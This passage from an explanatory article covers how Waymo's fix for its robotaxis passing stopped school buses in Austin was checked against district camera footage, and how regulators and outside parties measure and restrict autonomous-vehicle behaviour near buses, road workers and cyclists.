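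The Austin district's cameras then provided an independent check of the repair. The district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. Missing updates could not explain the December violations. Early that month, the district had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

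Tests in a parking lot leave out other traffic, remote assistants who misread an image, and the buses' real timetables. A stronger test would replay every recorded violation, and many encounters that went well, whenever Waymo changed software that affects such encounters. The August error came from a change to the predictions, so tests of the priority rules alone could have missed it.

The company also has to turn the result into a requirement. For example, it could require a car to stay stopped until the bus's stop arm has retracted and its red lights are off, whatever the car predicts about the bus. Engineers can build that rule into the planner as a fixed limit, and a safety committee can refuse to release software that fails the tests. After release, the company can keep comparing its logs with the district's footage. If violations continue, the remaining option is to change where or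 when the cars drive.

Waymo had recognised the problem on California's freeways, restricted its service there, resumed it and failed again. The DMV could ban it from freeways without deciding whether perception or priorities were to blame, since neither was good enough near people working on the road. Restricting service during school hours in Austin would also have made sense while Waymo was still learning whether its fix worked. Such limits protect people while better measurement shows when it is safe to lift them.

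Federal regulators have fewer ways to act before a car goes into service. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt several of these standards for vehicles without manual controls, including those for gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. Standards for how automated vehicles perform on the road are still under development. In both of Waymo's recall reports, the space for a violated federal standard is blank because the company was correcting a defect, not a breach of a standard.

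Teoh and colleagues want national rules that require operators to report their mileage by month and place, and a crash database that researchers can use without reading hundreds of descriptions. These changes would make crash comparisons faster and allow a separate figure for freeways, but they would not count illegal passes of school buses.

No operator or regulator is publicly known to use a conflict score. Robotaxi operations changed in response to much simpler measures, such as violations caught on a bus camera and cars in a closed lane. People outside the company supplied both measures, which concerned parties who were not in the car. There is no similar measure for cyclists. A city could start by using a roadside camera to measure the gap whenever a robotaxi overtakes a bicycle, and publishing how often that gap falls below the legal or recommended minimum.
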